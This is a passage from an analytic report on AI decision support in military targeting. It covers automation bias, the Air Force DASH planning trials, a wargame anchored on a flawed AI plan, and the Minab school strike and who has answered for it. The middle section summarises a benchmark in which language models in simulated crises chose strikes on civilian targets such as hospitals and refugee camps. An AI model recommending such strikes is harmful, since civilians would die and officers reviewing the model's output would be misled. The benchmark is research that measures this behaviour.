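In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight. The best policy in that setting was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. This policy would be risky for targeting unless the agent's confidence were well founded. The river-crossing agent might have been confident about the depot, and under this policy no officer would then have looked at it.

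*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites other research for its claim that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. That range is far above the rate at which the public followed wrong advice about aircraft. These rates depend heavily on the task and on how researchers count, so no single figure can predict how often a targeting officer will miss an error.

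### The US Air Force trials

In 2025, the US Air Force held three trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to test whether AI can draft good plans. Breaking Defense reported that in the first trial, AI tools sped up a command staff's decisions sevenfold and let the staff deal with twice as many problems.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons and aircraft to targets | Plan responses to problems involving several services |
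| People | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes for courses of action, 48% of them valid |
| AI tools | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Courses of action in under a minute, 97% of them valid for the best tool |

Officials described DASH-2's errors differently. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) said that the software was about as accurate as people. It also mentioned one tool whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and said an adjustment would have raised that above 90. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quoted Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the trials, telling reporters that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements could be true, since the human planners also made mistakes.

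The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. To catch this, a reviewer would have to know about the sensor and check the weather. Claude partly blamed the schedule, since the developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

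Software can produce more options than a person has time to review. In one hour, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems. A person who spent one minute on each of 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours. In practice, they would look at only the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would largely determine which solutions they approved.

#### The 97 per cent result

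The US Air Force's DASH-3 experiment gives the best evidence so far that AI can plan better than people, at least under the experiment's conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, listed many reservations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the people often forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that a force can carry out.

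Weather was also missing from much of the test. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley explains that the simulation could not fully include it, so organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. The high score therefore doesn't show that the developers had fixed the sort of mistake Claude described after DASH-2.

A commander cannot assume that plans will be safer if people, rather than AI, draft all of them. If trained staff produce valid options less than half the time on an unfamiliar problem, their work also needs checking.

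A reviewer may find a good tool harder to check than a mediocre one. If 97 per cent of plans are valid and errors are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that she will see 30 sound plans in a row. After that, she has little reason to expect a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found people make more automation bias errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Ashley Nguyen, a lieutenant who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that she was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more after seeing outputs that were "about 80% solutions". Her trust is reasonable if somebody treats those outputs as first drafts and completes them.

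These figures cover only the plans themselves. Judging whether human approval is an effective safeguard would also require knowing how many of the invalid plans an operator would have rejected.

### "The machine said it was okay"

A wargame at the US Army War College shows one way a review can fail. On 18 July 2025, students on a course for theatre army staff officers played a game set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI that ran on GPT-4o. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources.

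After 30 minutes, the players realised that the plan could not work, but one of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because the first plan had anchored the players' thinking and delayed the changes they needed to make.

Unlike most people who follow bad advice, this player had seen the evidence against it and still gave the machine's answer weight, so more time would not necessarily have helped him. A rule requiring the team to sketch its own plan before opening Donovan might have helped. The organisers had discouraged early use because of what they saw in previous games.

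In another exercise that month, Army strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan raised Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot make the leaps of reasoning that a new situation demands. One exercise with an older model is too little evidence for that conclusion, particularly when the students missed Taiwan as well. The exercise does show that a person and a machine working from the same papers can miss the same thing, in which case neither is much of a check on the other.

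Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They had no comparison group, so they could not estimate how often teams anchor on a bad plan, and human staffs also become attached to the first idea someone proposes.

### A benchmark of unlawful targets

A reviewer also needs to know what kinds of mistake to expect. Drinkall's October 2025 benchmark, in which language models chose military actions in simulated crises, gives some idea. Each simulation had six invented countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose three actions from a list of 30, ranging from sending messages to bombing a refugee camp. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, with ten simulations set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

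| Model | Runs with at least one civilian target | Average civilian targets per run | Average dual-use targets per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Dual-use targets, such as railways and power stations, serve both civilians and armed forces, so a strike on one may or may not be lawful. The models took up to 252 actions in a run, and strikes on plainly civilian targets were a small share of these, though a single such strike is enough for a war crime. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 had a statistically significant difference in their average counts of civilian targets.

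Drinkall also estimated how many civilians each type of strike would kill, using three past attacks for each. A strike on a hospital counted as 210 deaths and one on a bridge as five. The average estimate for the models' strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an officer who checks an agent's early recommendations closely and then relaxes will be less careful when the recommended strikes are deadlier.

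The simulation's design may have encouraged violence. Half the available actions were strikes, and nothing in the simulation reproduced the uncertainty of a real crisis. Drinkall did not test human officers on the same scenarios, so the results cannot show whether the models were worse than people.

Human approval should work fairly well against this kind of error, because an officer who saw "civilian hospital" on a target list would strike it out in seconds. The clinic at the river crossing is a harder case because it is listed as a "supply depot", and a model could recommend bombing it even with a perfect score on Drinkall's benchmark.

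### Forty targets and four hundred

The two officers at the river crossing have an hour for 40 targets, or three minutes for each if they split the list. The agent works just as fast on a longer list, and if it proposes 400 targets, the officers have 18 seconds for each.

If, for illustration, 5 per cent of the entries were wrong and the officers caught half of the errors, they would miss one error in a short list of 40 entries and ten in a long list of 400.

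That second figure is almost certainly too low, because the officers would no longer catch half. To check a building, an officer has to find it in another source, compare the two records and decide what to do if they disagree. If this takes two minutes, the two officers can check all 40 targets within the hour. With 400 targets, they can properly check 60 and only glance at the other 340.

| | 40 targets | 400 targets |
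|---|---|---|
| Time per target | 3 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Wrong entries, at 5% | 2 | 20 |
| Errors missed, if the officers always catch half | 1 | 10 |
| Errors missed, if only a two-minute check can catch half | 1 | 18 or 19 |

The rates in the table are invented, and the officers could improve on the last row by checking buildings before vehicles or by having software compare the whole list with the medical register. But the catch rate depends on how long officers have for each entry, so an armed force cannot assume that a rate measured on a short list applies to a long one. Mysyshyn told the commission that tests should include realistic time pressure. An exercise could plant known errors in a list and count how many the officers find under that pressure.

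Spending three minutes on each of the 400 entries would take 20 officers the full hour. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army corps matched an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with only 20. Proper checking could therefore double the new cell to 40 people, still far fewer than the old one had. Armies may resist this because they bought the software partly to save staff.

#### The dispute over Lavender

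The best-known claim about approval times comes from early reports on Lavender, a system that Israel used to search databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. The reports said that people had only seconds to approve each of its suggestions. The Israeli army rejected the reports and said that its analysts examine targets independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later journalism, also think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

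If so, the most important human decision came before anyone reviewed a name. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence gives analysts a longer list with more mistakes in it. An inquiry should ask who set that level and what error rate they expected, as well as how long each approval took.

Neither the accusation nor the denial is enough to judge whether the approvals were a real check, so an outsider would need records of how long analysts spent on each target, which sources they opened and what share of suggestions they rejected. A low rejection rate alone would be ambiguous, since it could mean that the suggestions were good or that analysts weren't really checking them. The same records would help in judging US Central Command's heavy use of Maven in the war against Iran.

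### Advice that exceeds the commander's insight

More time and better sources help when a reviewer could recognise a mistake if she looked for it. The philosopher Thomas Simpson thinks that reviewers will not be able to recognise mistakes in some of the most valuable advice, even if they look for them. His paper *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making* begins with a 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human player would have made only once in 10,000 times. Expert commentators were baffled, and one professional at first thought the move was simply bad, but it turned out to be decisive.

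Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military planning systems to show it. For example, a system might recommend sending a tank into a town where an army would normally send infantry on foot. It might have calculated that enemy infantry are very unlikely to be nearby and that the tank can reach a crucial bridge before the enemy digs in, but the commander may see only that the tank is going where tanks are usually destroyed.

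The argument then runs as follows:

1. Much of the advantage of such a system lies in plans that a good commander would not have chosen.
2. By the accepted principles of her profession, such a plan looks wrong.
3. She therefore cannot judge it on its merits, and has only general information about how reliable the system is.
4. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the people who tested the system and authorised its use.
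5. So if she uses the system as they instructed, she is not to blame when the plan fails.

Simpson extends the conclusion to ordinary recommendations, and adds that the commander would deserve no praise, just as she would deserve no blame. He thinks somebody is always responsible, usually the institution that authorised the system, though it is possible that nobody deserves blame.

#### Simpson's answers to two objections

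Simpson agrees that training with the system many times helps a commander judge how far to trust it, but says this cannot remove the problem, because a training exercise does not include the actual enemy, who adapts.

This answer weakens his own conclusion. If results from training do not carry over to war, the people who authorised the system do not know how reliable it will be either. Moving responsibility to them makes sense only if they know something the commander doesn't. After a few weeks of fighting, she may well know more than they do about how the system performs against this enemy.

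The other objection comes from medical ethics, where some writers think a doctor should not follow an AI that she cannot explain to her patient, even if its treatments work better. Simpson replies that patients may accept a worse result in order to understand it, but soldiers on operations do not have that choice. Their commander has a duty to achieve the objective with as little risk to them and to civilians as possible. If her armed force knows that the AI's plan does this better, she must follow it. The reply is persuasive, but it depends heavily on the armed force knowing that the plan is better.

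#### How far the comparison with Go holds

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a later version of AlphaGo improved by playing itself 4.9 million times. A planning agent cannot learn by fighting a real war millions of times. Wilcox and Metcalf point out that simulations depend on the data behind them, so a system may thoroughly learn the wrong lesson. Simpson accepts that the choice of what a system should maximise matters far more in real life than in a game.

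A brilliant plan and a foolish one can look the same to a commander. An inexperienced officer might have taken the infrared weapon in DASH-2 for a clever choice that she did not understand. A commander who accepts strange plans because some are brilliant will also accept foolish ones, so she needs to know roughly how many of each to expect. She cannot learn this from the Air Force figures, which do not separate surprising plans from ordinary ones.

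The approving officer can still check the facts on which a surprising plan relies. She may be unable to say whether a tank should lead the attack, but her staff can find out whether the bridge will bear its weight. At the river crossing, the choice of these 40 targets out of 2,000 buildings might be brilliant in a way that no officer could assess in an hour, but her staff can look up in a database whether one of them is a clinic.

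The law also limits how much a commander can take on trust. If she cannot say what a strike is supposed to achieve, she cannot judge whether it is proportionate, however reliable the system has been. She has more room to follow a recommendation she does not understand if it concerns where to put her own tanks rather than what to bomb.

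## The Minab school strike and who has answered for it

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The case closely resembles the river crossing. According to US officials, a military database still described the site as it had been years earlier, although analysts had recorded the change in a separate system.

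Satellite images and its website show that the building was a school. How it became a target is much less certain. Most of the detail comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry.

### From naval base to target list

The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. According to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it had once belonged to the base and became a separately fenced school more than a decade ago. Amnesty International dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. The pupils were all civilians, some of them children of Guard officers and others local children from a mostly Baluch city.

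By 2018, commercial satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that American analysts noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Targeting staff worked from the main database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

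The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture from early 2019 should have shown the football pitch. The officials' images may have been older than reported or less sharp than the commercial ones, or nobody may have looked for signs of a school. Staff who had the evidence and missed it are more to blame than staff who never had it.

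At Minab, the record itself was wrong, and nobody had connected the two systems. Nothing in the reports on Minab suggests that software chose which sources to read and left one out, as the agent does at the river crossing. The mistake at Minab is of an older and more ordinary kind, and it should be easier to trace to a particular office.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to settle the targets. The New Indian Express adds that talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before, and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. A single team working around the clock for three days would have had just over four minutes for each of 1,000 targets. US Central Command had many people working at once, so the time per target was probably longer, but the time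 spent on Minab is not public.

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data, to help choose and rank targets. According to Military Times, Maven included Anthropic's Claude model, which ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. It is unclear whether Claude was involved in the Minab entry. Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in weeks. He said they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He gave no error rate and did not mention Minab.

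The officials said the school, still labelled as a military site, went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed it, and their confidence in the label stayed high. If the reviewers all relied on the same record, their reviews gave little more protection than a single review would have.

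No specialist in reducing civilian harm looked at the site. The rules did not require such a review, and Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The missiles reached the school as parents were hurrying to take their children home, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which gave Iranian state media's early count of at least 175 dead. Other counts differ:

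- Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12.
- The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers.
- Al-Ahed News' *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack* cites Iranian reports of at least 155 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The same article quotes Iran's president as saying that 168 children died.
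- Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

The figure of 168 may have started as a count of everyone killed and later been reported as a count of children. Bloomberg's lower figures are more cautious.

### How far the software was at fault

No published reporting shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when. Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that the blame lay with the people who had fed Maven outdated data, not with AI. CNN's sources traced that data to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

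This is a good account of where the error began, but it does not explain why so many reviewers missed it. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear where they got that idea. If reviewers wrongly expected this of Maven, each had less reason to check the label, because Maven seemed to have checked it already.

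Three sources later told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". Common Dreams, reporting the same story, says that commanders "bypassed warnings" shortly before the attack. CNN's reporting and the earlier account could both be true. The alerts may have come from a different part of the system, or may have shown only that a record was old, not that the site had changed.

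The two accounts still assign blame differently. In Bloomberg's, staff trusted the software to catch a problem that it missed. In CNN's, commanders received a warning and went ahead, which could make them reckless rather than careless. Their responsibility also depends heavily on how common the alerts were. If hundreds of entries carried one, a single alert was weak evidence about Minab, but together the alerts were a strong reason to delay the less urgent strikes.

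It is not entirely clear what the building was mistaken for. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that it had been identified as a factory, while officials cited by Bloomberg referred to an IRGC facility.

Critics of Maven often cite Pentagon data from 2024 in which it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures have little bearing on Minab, because they measure accuracy at recognising objects in images, and there is no claim in any of the accounts that Maven examined a picture of the school and mistook it for a barracks.

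### What has happened to those who could answer

#### The analysts and the database owners

The analysts who logged the changes in 2019 seem to have done at least part of their job. More responsibility probably lies with whoever ran the main database for almost seven years without a way to add such corrections. Officials in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg they were examining why nobody updated the site's classification.

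No one in this group is publicly known to have been disciplined. CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

#### Central Command and the officer who approved the target

Cooper ordered the inquiry into his own command's strike. The legal outlet Lawfare describes the inquiry as an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation, in which a commander directs an officer to establish the facts and recommend further action. A general from outside the chain of command leads the inquiry, which gives it some independence.

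None of the accounts names the officer who approved the target, and there is no public record of a reprimand or a charge. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, told a panel soon after the strike that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. She is right about the role of command, but an inquiry that stopped at one commander would leave out the database and the shortened schedule, and could easily put that officer in the moral crumple zone.

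In 2017, the head of the same command publicly accepted responsibility for the losses in the Yemen raid. Cooper went less far in May 2026, when he told Congress that he was committed to transparency. The command published a summary of its Kunduz inquiry about seven months after that strike, and more than nine months have now passed since the Minab strike.

#### Political leaders

The administration chose when the war would start, unlike the river-crossing commander, who faced a deadline set by the enemy. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, distinguished between targets that appear during combat and targets planned in advance. Haste is easier to excuse with the first kind. "A rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing," she told Bloomberg, especially in an operation launched by choice.

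Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also cut the Pentagon's staff for reducing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources and teams that advised on the civilians near a target. These staff had a reason to look for signs of civilians, such as a playground, but nobody can know whether a full team would have found the school, because review was optional and 1,000 targets might have overwhelmed ten people too.

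The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the wider civilian-harm programme in May 2026. According to Military Times, the review found that staff had been lost or reassigned, funding had ended for a platform that managed civilian-harm data, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law requires the department to run a centre for this work, so the findings raise a question of legal compliance as well as policy. They do not establish who was at fault in Minab.

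In June, the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US aid agency began a comprehensive review of the war, according to *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026).

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible for the strike. In a Fox News interview on 14 July, he doubted anyone would ever be able to explain it. By then, according to officials cited by Bloomberg, some Pentagon personnel had known for more than four months that the US military was responsible. Reuters had reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation pointed to US forces. Hegseth and other senior officials have said that the United States would not deliberately target a school, but few of the serious accusations depend on anyone having done so.

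#### Palantir

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how they are described in the contract.

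After the strike, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. This suggests that such tools were already feasible and that the department could have asked for them earlier, though it does not prove that the company had a duty to provide them before the strike.

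Palantir's defence would be much weaker if its staff had encouraged users to think that Maven already did this. An inquiry could find out by reading the training material and asking the people who attended the courses.

The company has suffered no visible penalty. Within weeks of the strike, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo making Maven a programme of record, which the armed services are due to adopt by September.

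#### The United States as a state

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime in Minab, and another in a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people. The crime it named was launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The mission said the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". An assurance that nobody meant to hit a school does not rebut either finding.

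"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the 18-page report is not legally binding. It attributes the crime to a state, while a prosecutor would have to show what a particular person knew. If CNN's account is correct, the ignored alerts may be the kind of evidence a prosecutor would look for.

A government owes reparation for any breach, and Human Rights Watch points out that it must also investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute violations by its own forces. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the attack. Al-Ahed News, a pro-Hezbollah outlet, reported that Iran's vice president for legal affairs said in late November that his government had begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries. The outlet did not name the courts. Such cases would face serious obstacles, because states are generally immune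 in one another's courts for what their forces do in war.

### The unpublished report

More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). More than 70 lawmakers sent another letter on 8 October.

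Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers told some personnel that they intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times. A Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing. The elections took place on 3 November, and there is no sign that the department had released the report by early December.

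Both chambers have put clauses in the annual defence policy bill to force the release of the investigation's report. The House version, introduced by Representative Sara Jacobs, would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion. The 30 days would not begin while the department says the investigation is still under way, so a fixed date would be harder to avoid. The committee may also be unable to publish the report.

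Neither clause was law by late November, when negotiators were still working on the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The elections may matter more. Democrats won both chambers and will take over the committees in January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains. Jack Reed, who signed the July letter, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. As chair, he could call hearings, although voters will have voted without seeing the findings.

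The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress each year, but it does not have to say whether AI contributed to any of them. Congress may also want to require this, as Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed at a congressional hearing in September. Otherwise, lawmakers will depend on leaks to learn which strikes they should ask about.

### No discipline after Port Shuaiba

On 1 March, the day after the school strike, an Iranian drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers. The published accounts do not blame AI for these deaths. The soldiers' families, unlike those of foreigners killed in an enemy country, could question the Army directly and complain to Congress.

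The Army had moved the soldiers from a nearby base to this commercial port as commanders spread out their forces. Soldiers told CBS News that before the war they had seen intelligence placing the port on an Iranian target list. One told Army investigators that they were still filling sandbags on the day the war began, and that he knew of no air defence there. On the morning of the attack, the troops left their bunkers after an "all clear". The drone, which radar had not detected, struck about 20 minutes later.

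The Army inquiry into the deadly Iranian drone attack in Kuwait concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent the deaths. The readable parts of its nearly 400 pages recommend commendations and no disciplinary action, according to *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) reports the same result.

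A US official told the Associated Press that the inquiry was meant to establish facts, not to look for wrongdoing, which would have needed a different approach, according to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. The official said that evidence of malfeasance would have led the Army to rethink. It was unclear whether the Army would still look into misconduct.

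US Army Central, which started the inquiry, was also one of the two commands whose orders put the soldiers at the port. Its deputy commander briefed the families. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the inquiry finished in June but the briefings began only in mid-November. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, filed a whistleblower complaint and asked for an outside investigation. He said the military "investigating itself just isn't really working".

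The comparison suggests that a lack of consequences need not be due to AI. In both cases, the command under scrutiny ordered the inquiry, and relatives or lawmakers waited months for findings, which can happen without any software. The cases differ in that an enemy fired the drone at Port Shuaiba, and the commanders there are accused of failing to protect their own troops. Both happened in one war under the same political leaders, so they may be a poor guide to other armed forces. But anyone who claims that AI has made it impossible to hold anyone accountable for Minab would still need to explain why Port Shuaiba has had much the same outcome.

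### Maven's earlier record in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether Maven generally makes war more or less dangerous for civilians. Shabibi (2026) examined this question in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. The US military brought Maven's AI to an airbase there in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased when the AI was introduced, and found no evidence that AI reduced it.

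The study cannot show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is classified, so outsiders can compare harm before and after Maven arrived, but not strikes made with and without it. Harm could also have risen because commanders carried out more strikes, relaxed their rules or attacked more populated places. Maven's early software mainly detected objects in drone video, which is a different task from ranking 1,000 targets from a database. The result is still a problem for the claim that such tools have already proved safer for civilians, because the military holds the strike records and has the burden of showing that they are.

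Shabibi also describes an attack in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, so Barakat could not have known to ask about it before then.

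## Emergency command and AI planning tools

A military commander who approves a target list and a fire chief who approves an evacuation map both rely on staff work they have little time to check, but they answer for it under different laws. The fire chief faces no enemy, her mistakes are almost never war crimes, and part of her authority comes from civilian officials who may be far from the fire.

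### Who is in charge

American emergency services organise a response under the incident command system, which fire agencies in California developed in the 1970s after struggling to work together on large fires. An incident commander sets the objectives and has sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance. The planning section drafts an action plan for each period of work, and the commander approves it. An AI planning agent would mostly do the planning section's work.

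American Public University's *Establishing Command* describes a single incident commander as solely responsible for everything at the incident, including strategy, tactics, and ordering and releasing resources. When several agencies or jurisdictions share authority, they can form a unified command instead. Their representatives agree on common objectives and one plan, while each agency keeps its legal authority over its own people. If a flood crosses a county line, for example, a fire chief, a sheriff and a state official may all approve the same plan.

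Some incident commanders also need a written delegation of authority. *Lesson 3 Overview*, part of a US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) course, says one is needed when the incident is outside the commander's jurisdiction or exceeds her existing powers, or when the law requires it. The delegation should set out her legal and financial powers, the agency's priorities, the political implications, what she must report, and when she will hand command back.

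This delegation resembles mission command, but the person who signs it is usually an elected official or an administrator. FEMA tells its instructors that final responsibility stays with that person, who should keep supervising and evaluating the incident commander.

Evacuations divide authority further. The incident commander usually recommends an evacuation, and a governor, mayor, county official or sheriff orders it, depending on state law. An official who signs whatever map the commander sends relies on the commander much as the commander relies on the AI planning agent.

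An incident commander's authority is weaker than a military commander's. It ends with the incident, and many of the people she directs still belong to other agencies, which can discipline them although she can't. Residents are not under her command, and some will refuse to evacuate, so a good plan has to allow for them.

### What applies instead of command responsibility

Command responsibility can apply to civilian superiors such as mayors and ministers, but only for international crimes, so it does not cover a late flood warning.

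Prosecutors can use ordinary criminal law instead. Italy and Spain punish people who cause death through negligence, though Spanish law distinguishes degrees of it. American federal law generally requires gross negligence for involuntary manslaughter. Negligence is not enough for the war crime of attacking a hospital, so an official who carelessly leaves people in the path of a flood may be easier to convict than a commander who carelessly bombs a clinic.

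In a civil claim, the victim has to show that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it. Many American state courts hold that emergency services owe their duty to the public as a whole, so a resident who sues has to show something more, such as that she relied on a dispatcher's promise of help. Public inquiries don't have to establish such a duty and can examine decisions that broke no law, but they usually cannot convict anyone or award damages.

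Governments also have immunity for many of their choices. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for negligence, but makes an exception for discretionary functions. Courts apply the exception only if no statute, regulation or policy prescribed what the official had to do, and the choice was the kind that involves weighing public policy. The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, has a similar clause for discretionary acts in carrying it out. States have their own immunity rules.

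These immunity rules protect the government from paying damages but do not prevent a prosecution. They may also discourage agencies from requiring checks on an AI agent's work. If a federal agency has no rule about checking the agent's maps, a court may treat the decision not to check as discretionary, which protects the government from liability. But the government can lose that protection if the agency's rules require a named officer to compare every route with current road closures and the officer skips the comparison. Legislators could remove this incentive by requiring the check themselves.

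### The L'Aquila earthquake experts

In March 2009 more than 100 tremors shook the area around the Italian city of L'Aquila. The regional civil protection agency announced on 30 March that it foresaw no more, and a stronger shock followed that afternoon. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) reconstructs the next day from more than 1,100 pages of court documents.

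Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Department of Civil Protection, phoned a regional councillor to say he was sending leading seismologists to the city. He said the meeting would be "more of a media move" because "we want to reassure and calm people". He added that small tremors release energy and so prevent a big earthquake.

Six scientists met Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy technical head, and local officials for an hour on 31 March. The scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. One of them, Franco Barberi, also said a big earthquake would come sooner or later and the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning. But De Bernardinis had already told a local television station that there was no danger, that scientists considered the steady release of energy favourable, and that people would do better to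 drink a glass of local wine than to worry. Broadcasters used this interview instead of the press conference that followed the meeting.

Residents of L'Aquila traditionally went outdoors after a strong shock. Two struck on the night of 5 April, but many people stayed indoors. At 3.32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

Prosecutors charged all seven men with manslaughter and causing injury by negligence. In October 2012 a judge convicted them and sentenced each to six years in prison, calling their risk assessment "too approximate, generic and ineffective". Two years later an appeal court cleared the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two years (Mackinnon, 2014). The court acquitted him over 16 deaths but not over 13 others, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Italy's supreme court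 upheld both the acquittals and his conviction in November 2015 (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

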